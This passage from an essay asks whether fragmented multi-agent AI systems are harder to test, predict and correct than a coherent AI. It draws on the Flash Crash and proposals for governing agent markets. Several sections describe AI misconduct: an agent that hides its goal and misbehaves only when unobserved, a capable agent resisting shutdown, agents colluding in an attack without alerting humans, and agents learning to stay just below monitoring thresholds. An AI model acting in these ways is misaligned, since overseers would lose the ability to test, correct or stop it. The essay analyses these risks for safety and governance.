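which is about 5% when *p* is one in 1,000. Statisticians generalise this as the *rule of three*: after *n* clean trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the firm then runs the agent a million times a day, it could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

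| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate could be zero, so the limit shouldn't be read as an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to AI agents, since a one-hour trial can't reveal a fault that takes a month to appear.

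For some harms, even three million clean trials would be far too few. The agents imagined earlier, which set chemical doses for 1,000 cities' water, poisoned a city once in ten million decisions. Showing that their failure rate was no higher than that would take 30 million clean trials, more decisions than all 1,000 agents together make in three years.

Developers can sometimes learn more from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether it did. These probabilities are often tiny but not zero, and the highest rises predictably as the number of queries grows. The team extrapolated this trend from the ten riskiest queries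 in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This method is much better than waiting for a failure, but it assumes that the test queries are of the same kind as those in actual use. The experiments also covered models answering separate queries, not groups of agents.

### Faults between the parts

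Tests of single agents can miss faults that arise only when agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A publicity agent takes this to mean that the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The residents all switch on their appliances and cause a worse blackout. Both agents used the word correctly by the standards of their own jobs, so testing them separately might not have revealed the problem.

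The size of each agent's adjustments can cause the same problem. Suppose the wholesaler's forecasting agent mistakes the firm's own orders for demand and raises its forecast by 0.9 pallets for every extra pallet ordered the week before. The buying agent orders 1.2 pallets for every extra pallet in the forecast, to keep some in reserve. If engineers test either agent alone by adding one pallet to its input, it makes one small adjustment and stops. Together, the agents multiply any disturbance by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each week, so one extra pallet in the weekly order grows to about 55 after a year. If the buying agent ordered 1.1 pallets instead, the multiplier would be 0.99 and the disturbance would slowly die out.

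An engineer who knew both numbers could work this out in seconds, but would first have to think of testing these two agents together. The wholesaler's 5,000 agents form about 12.5 million pairs, and some faults may arise only when three or more agents interact. The firm could shorten the list by testing types of agent instead of individual agents, since five types make only 15 pairs, including each type paired with itself.

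But agents of the same type can behave differently if their histories differ. In the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, two identical groups could hold opposite opinions because stubborn agents had earlier pushed them in different directions.

The same experiments give some of the best evidence that people can predict how a group will behave. From a model's conformity (*β*) and its own preference (*h*), the researchers predicted fairly accurately which groups could get stuck with the opinion they did not prefer. When *β* is 2, for example, their equation implies that this can happen only if *h* is below about 0.27. They obtained both numbers by showing an agent what the rest of its group thought, so asking the agent for its opinion in isolation would not have been enough.

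YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, compared what agents said in private and in a group. YS gave 16 of the 20 agents in each group a private objection to a policy, such as a return to five days a week in the office. Depending on the model, an average of 64% to 94% of these agents did not openly oppose the policy during a group discussion. After YS removed the mention of wanting to fit in from their instructions, along with the suggestion that everyone else approved, 52% to 92% still conformed.

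YS then added a message from someone who openly objected. With seven of the eight models, opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of scenarios, but with GPT-4o it did so in 48%. The experiment assigned the agents their objections, so it shows little about what models would otherwise think of these policies. But it suggests that a firm could change how a group of agents responds to dissent just by switching models. Conformity had no clear relation to capability, so the firm couldn't predict the change from the models' general test scores.

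### When agreement is misleading

A firm might try to deal with unreliable agents by having several check the same thing. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents that all run on variants of one model. Fraudsters discover a wording that the model misreads, so all five agents approve the transactions. The system reports high confidence because none disagreed. This is a correlated failure, in which many parts fail in the same way at once because they share a design, training or input.

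Suppose that 1% of transactions are fraudulent, and that each agent misses one fraud in ten but never flags an honest transaction. If the agents make independent mistakes, a transaction that all five approve has about a one in ten million chance of being fraudulent. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is about one in 1,000, the same as if only one agent had checked. The firm sees five approvals in both cases, so it could underestimate the risk by a factor of about 10,000 if it assumes the mistakes are independent.

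*Scaling Sameness*, a later article from Gradient Institute, which published Reid and colleagues' report, advises treating unanimous agreement about new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. Unanimity about easy cases is not concerning, because good independent checkers would agree about those too. The article also recommends using different methods of checking, such as human review and fixed rules.

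*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how little extra copies of a model can add to a prediction market. Ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies barely changed this figure, and the market was no more accurate than one copy alone. Ten agents from four model families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

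Much of the similarity seems to come from training models to give answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The experiments used only questions with two possible answers, and many concern popular misconceptions, which may make the errors more alike than usual.

Similar agents are also bad at checking each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when one model marks another's answers, it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overstates the accuracy of models that are less accurate than it is, especially those from the same company.

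It isn't clear how much of this similarity comes from the models themselves and how much from hard questions. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot that every model shared. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement until they added other companies' models for comparison.

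The choice of checker depends on why the models make a mistake. A human reviewer may also fail on a question that is hard for everyone, but a person or a simple rule might catch the mistake if the question is hard only for these models.

Similarity helps with testing, because if copies nearly always behave alike, a developer who finds a flaw in one has found it in all of them.

### Coherent agents that pass every test

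A coherent agent could be even harder to test than a disorganised group if it hid its goal until after deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this behaviour a "treacherous turn". We can compare three agents that each go through 3,000 trials.

| Agent | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 100% |
| Fails at random once in 1,000 runs | 5% |
| Misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it | 100% |

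The harmless agent is 20 times more likely to produce a clean record than the one that fails at random, so a clean record is good evidence against random faults at that rate. It is no evidence against the perfect deceiver, no matter how many trials people run. A real deceiver might make mistakes, or researchers might detect it by studying the model's internal workings. Still, this comparison supports Sohl-Dickstein's view that incoherent AI is less likely to take people by surprise, because random faults show up in proportion to how much people test.

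Faults that arise from interaction between agents can be just as invisible in small tests. If a feedback loop needs ten thousand agents to start, a test with ten will never reveal it, even though no agent is hiding anything. A large enough test would reveal this fault, but not the perfect deceiver. A fragmented system might also contain some coherent agents that deceive people, and then testers would face both problems.

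### What makes the total predictable?

A fragmented system can be more predictable than any of its parts. Suppose each of the wholesaler's million daily runs has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Nobody can say which runs will fail, but the daily total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. One day's records would be enough to estimate it, and the firm could hire enough people to handle the mistakes.

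Suppose instead that all the runs depend on the same daily data, and that on one day in 1,000 something in the data makes every run fail. The average number of failures is the same, but there is a 48% chance that two years will pass without a failure, leaving the firm with 730 million clean runs. A manager who treated them as independent would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 243 million. But all the runs on a given day succeed or fail together, so they amount to only 730 independent trials, and the correct limit is about one day in 243.

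People can predict a fragmented system well if its parts fail independently, the tests resemble actual use, and failures are common enough to count. Under those conditions, it is easier to predict than a coherent agent that hides its goal. But a coherent agent may be easier to predict than a group whose members share weaknesses or react to each other, if its goal is known and it is capable enough to achieve it. Catastrophes are the hardest failures to predict in either kind of system, because there are no past examples to count and they may have different causes from ordinary mistakes.

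Forecasts of both kinds also go out of date. Reid and colleagues note that a new version of a model can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and that any updated agent needs testing again. If the wholesaler updates its model every month, it may never collect enough clean trials of any one version to rule out a rare failure.

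## Is a fragmented system harder to correct or stop?

People can tolerate a system they cannot predict if they can correct it in time. To correct it, they have to notice that it is doing harm, find the source, decide who is responsible, intervene, and check that the fix holds. Splitting a system into many parts makes some of these steps harder and others easier.

Trading programs with many different owners took part in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. An automatic pause helped end it, and researchers later had records of every trade in the market where it began.

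### The Flash Crash

American shares had been falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned lost value. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the findings of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell this many contracts. This time it took 20 minutes, and events went roughly like this:

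1. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much at once, probably bought the first contracts.
2. At 2:41 they began to sell some of them again. Trading volume rose, so the company's program sold faster.
3. Few other buyers came forward, and the high-frequency traders started passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.
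4. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The 9% rule went wrong because high volume does not always mean many buyers. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program following the rule sells about 900 in the next. If those traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells about 9,000, even though nobody new wants to buy.

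The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which handles all E-mini trading, then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange's software does this when a chain of orders would move the price more than six index points. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. The exchange reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. Prices steadied and began to rise, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

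So the pause seems to have worked even though nobody had identified the program that started the fall or switched it off. It interrupted the feedback between programs long enough for buyers to return. They might have returned anyway, but the regulators credited the pause.

Pauses did harm in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their own programs to stop if prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but that remedy works only when people can undo the harm.

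Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Madhavan on exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that people trade like shares. The funds that reached such absurd prices tended to be those traded across many venues. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once.

### Noticing the harm and finding its source

Anyone watching share prices could see the Flash Crash, but people are more likely to miss harm when each of them suffers only a little. If the hypothetical wholesale firm's billing agents overcharge a million customers by one cent a day, no customer has much reason to complain, but the firm takes an extra $10,000 a day. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and note that sensing can fail when measurements are too coarse or arrive too late. But a fragmented system often has more people watching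 its parts, and one harmful part can't order all the others to hide the evidence.

Explaining the Flash Crash took much longer than stopping it.

| Step | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| The SEC approves new pauses for individual shares | Five weeks |
| The regulators' staff finish their report | Nearly five months |
| The CFTC announces charges against one trader | Nearly five years |
| A judge sentences him | Nearly ten years |

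In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit". But in April 2015 the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He admitted it, and the CFTC (2016) found in an order that he had manipulated the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

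That does not show that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) re-examined the day in *The Flash Crash*, a different study with the same main title. Fortune (2016) reported that they had examined trading by the millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders were to blame. The judge gave him a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

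Kirilenko and colleagues had excellent records, with data on every account that traded the E-mini and times to the nearest second. They found that high-frequency traders as a group responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Someone looking for malfunctioning programs might therefore have found none among these traders, even though their usual behavior had contributed to the crash. With a single agent, people would at least know which system to investigate.

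### The problem of many hands

Even if investigators find every contribution to a disaster, they may not be able to say whose fault it was. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible.

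For example, the wholesaler might bankrupt a small supplier because its forecasting agent underestimates demand, its buying agent delays an order, and its payments agent pays on the last permitted day. Each decision is within the rules, and the supplier would have survived any one of them alone. The people who set up the three agents also each followed the rules, and no one person's choices would have bankrupted the supplier.

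*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that how we assign blame for one disaster affects our chances of preventing the next. If we punish individuals, we may punish people who could not have stopped it, but if we punish only the organisation, everyone in it gets equal blame or none. Either way, people have less reason to behave responsibly.

But Thompson thinks that we can hold individuals responsible more often than people assume. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This claim is often true in organisations, where people are easy to replace, but if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) also argues that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases.

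Thompson accepts that an organisation can still do more harm than we can fairly blame on its members. He therefore recommends choosing specific people in advance to watch for faults in its structure and correct them. If they neglect this duty, we can blame them, whoever's actions led to the disaster. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. At the wholesaler, an overseer could be responsible for how the three agents affect suppliers, even though no agent has that job.

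### Replacement and deterrence

Removing the person who caused a harm may achieve little if somebody else would have caused it anyway. When Britain left the slave trade, traders under other flags carried on. Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes similarly continue when their members change.

Suppose inspectors remove 20% of all harmful agents each week, and firms then make enough copies to increase the remaining number by 25%. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the number of harmful agents is the same at the end of each week as at the start. If the remaining number doubles each week instead, inspectors have to remove more than half of the agents every week to reduce the total. Removing the firms' reason for copying the agents, for example by taxing the profit, might work better.

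A group with no leader is also hard to bargain with. A government can agree to a ceasefire because it can order its army to stop, but none of the wholesaler's five thousand agents can make a promise for the rest. Threats work only on someone who understands them, has something to lose and can change what happens, so punishment would do little to deter an agent that owns nothing and has no preference about whether it keeps running.

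This lack of a leader also has advantages. The agents cannot jointly threaten people, or agree to behave well only until they are strong enough to misbehave. A coherent AI could do both, and if it became much more powerful than people, it might see no reason to keep a bargain. People can also deter the agents' owners. As Thompson points out, fining an organisation can deter it whether or not philosophers consider it a moral agent. Fines won't work as a deterrent if nobody can trace the owner, or if the harm is more than the owner could ever pay for.

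### Normal accidents

Somebody also needs the authority to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have no good way to assign that authority. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water.

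Perrow classified systems by two properties. Interactions are *complex* when parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is *tight* when one event follows another so quickly or inevitably that there is little room to recover.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Either kind of authority works, as in a post office | Central control, as at a dam |
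| Complex interactions | Local discretion, as in a university | Both, as at a nuclear plant |

A system with complex interactions needs operators with the discretion to improvise, because only people close to a strange problem have much chance of understanding it. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs operators who follow central orders without question, because everyone has to respond immediately and according to a plan. Perrow thought no organisation could fully manage both, so such systems would occasionally have serious accidents however well people ran them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system works, not because they happen often.

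Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear plants in both respects. A distributed AI system could easily resemble them, since its agents can affect each other in unplanned ways and act faster than people can follow. Coherence does not protect a system from normal accidents, since a nuclear plant can have them despite having one owner and a fairly clear purpose. Fragmentation makes these accidents more likely if it adds unplanned interactions, and less likely if it leaves enough slack between the parts.

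Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley objected that some organisations manage both kinds of authority quite well. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and studied air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, among others. On a carrier, planes land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. The crew has a strict hierarchy, but decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise when the pace increases, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. People can switch between the two kinds of authority because they have practised together and know when to do it.

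This is good evidence that Perrow drew the line too sharply, but it doesn't show that any organisation could do the same, because the researchers chose organisations with good safety records, and a navy can spend enormous sums on training. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many near-accidents and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

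Developers could perhaps train copies of one model to pass authority among themselves, as an aircraft carrier's crew does. This would be harder for agents from competing firms, which have no common commander and may never have practised together.

The pause in E-mini trading shows another way out of Perrow's dilemma, which is to loosen the coupling. The exchange had set the rule in advance, so nobody had to understand the crash in those five seconds. But not everything can stop safely. If AI agents control a city's water supply, a pause helps only if people can run it by hand in the meantime.

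### Checking that the fix holds

The market already had market-wide circuit breakers (automatic halts in trading), but the May 2010 flash crash did not trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that if a share's price moves by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange must stop trading it for the next five. The exchanges would now halt trading in a share together, but firms could still withdraw from the market.

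Regulators first applied the rule to shares in the S&P 500 and added others that September. Introducing a fix in stages like this is possible only when a system has separable parts, and it is one of the best features of fragmentation. People can try the fix in one place, compare the results with what happens elsewhere, and reverse it if it fails. The comparison is less useful if the parts strongly affect each other. For example, traders might move to shares that the rule does not cover.

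It is also hard to tell whether a fix for a rare problem works. If crashes happened at random about once every five years, there would be an 82% chance of a year without one even if the fix did nothing. A rule for one market may also leave others unprotected. The researchers who studied the E-mini wrote in a London School of Economics blog post that the Flash Crash seemed for a while like an isolated event. US government bonds then had a "Flash Rally" on 15 October 2014.

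### No common plan to resist

An AI that actively fights correction would be worse than any of these difficulties. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard argument that almost any lasting goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π could gain from acquiring more resources and removing threats, presumably including people who might switch it off. They note that current systems show no clear examples of fully intentional power-seeking, but suggest that these systems may not be sophisticated enough yet.

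If the parts of a system have no common goal, they have no shared reason to resist being corrected or stopped. The programs in the Flash Crash did not try to get around the pause or persuade the exchange to lift it. If the parts do different jobs, people can also shut the system down one part at a time. Suppose again that separate agents control the water supplies of 1,000 cities. Engineers could take over one plant and find out what its agent was doing wrong while the other 999 kept running. The agents might also check each other, and an agent that shared no goal with the others would have little reason to protect them.

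This is the strongest argument that fragmentation makes AI safer, and I think it is correct about deliberate resistance by a whole system.

 

The argument is less convincing about the system's individual parts. Agents with separate goals can still find a common interest, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, and none of those agents alerted a human. Shutting a system down gradually also requires that its parts can work without each other. On 6 May the market could probably have coped with losing any one trading firm, but when many withdrew at the same time, buyers for some shares almost disappeared. And if people depend on a system for food or water, they may be unwilling to switch it off even if no part of it resists.

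A coherent AI that accepted correction would be easier to stop than either kind of system, because one instruction would be enough. Fragmentation is therefore most valuable when people can't be confident that a coherent AI would obey.

### Proposals for governing groups of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general AI abilities may first appear in a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass tasks to each other. They suggest that this may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Regulators could observe and restrict what agents send each other, whereas a single AGI would do much of its thinking inside a model that nobody can fully interpret.

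The paper proposes a market for agents with four layers of protection: rules for trading, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and law and insurance from outside the market. Several of these measures correspond to steps in correcting a system. The problems in the table's last column come partly from the paper and partly from the Flash Crash.

| Step | Proposed measure | Problem |
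|---|---|---|
| Notice harm | Software watches for sudden jumps in trading or computing use | Agents may learn to stay just below the limit |
| Find the source | A tamper-proof log records agents' decisions | Good records do not guarantee a quick or agreed explanation |
| Assign responsibility | Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner | Many owners may each contribute a little |
| Intervene | Circuit breakers range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity | Stopping some agents may harm others that depend on them |
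| Check the fix | Overseers classify the problem before full operation resumes | The same agents may interact differently after a restart |

The paper also notes that stopping one agent may not stop its work. If an agent delegates tasks to three others, each of those delegates to three more, and the next level does the same, 39 other agents are involved. Overseers would have to track all of these tasks to interrupt them.

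Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring agents to put down a deposit before they take on high-stakes tasks, so that they have something to lose. If cheating earns $1,000 and overseers catch one case in twenty, the deposit has to exceed $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. An agent would lose its deposit only if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The high-frequency traders active on 6 May 2010 might have lost nothing under that rule. The paper also suggests small charges on every interaction, which would discourage excessive trading without anyone having to prove fault.

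The larger difficulty is that somebody has to build this market and keep agents inside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) develops the idea of a "sandbox economy" for agents. It distinguishes economies that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and sealed economies from open ones, and it treats a spontaneous, open economy as the default. Such an economy would have no equivalent of the Chicago exchange. The proposal would make a fragmented system easier to govern largely by giving it a centre. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture that centre and use it as a weapon.

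Pierucci and colleagues build on this work with a "governance graph", which sets out who can act, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how people record and review evidence. Rewards and penalties are supposed to make following the rules an agent's best choice. This suits agents that consistently pursue their own advantage. An agent that behaves differently on every attempt might break a rule even when obeying would bring a larger reward, so hard limits on what incoherent agents can do are probably more reliable than penalties.

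Both proposals are mainly theoretical, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. A companion paper to *Institutional AI* applies its framework to try to stop pricing agents from colluding in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which competing firms choose how much to produce. Success there would be encouraging, but researchers can observe every trade and set every rule in a simulated market. The Flash Crash provides some real evidence that a pause can work before anyone understands the problem, provided all the traders use an exchange that can impose it. Neither the crash nor a simulated market tests whether people could stop agents that had found a way to operate outside the market.
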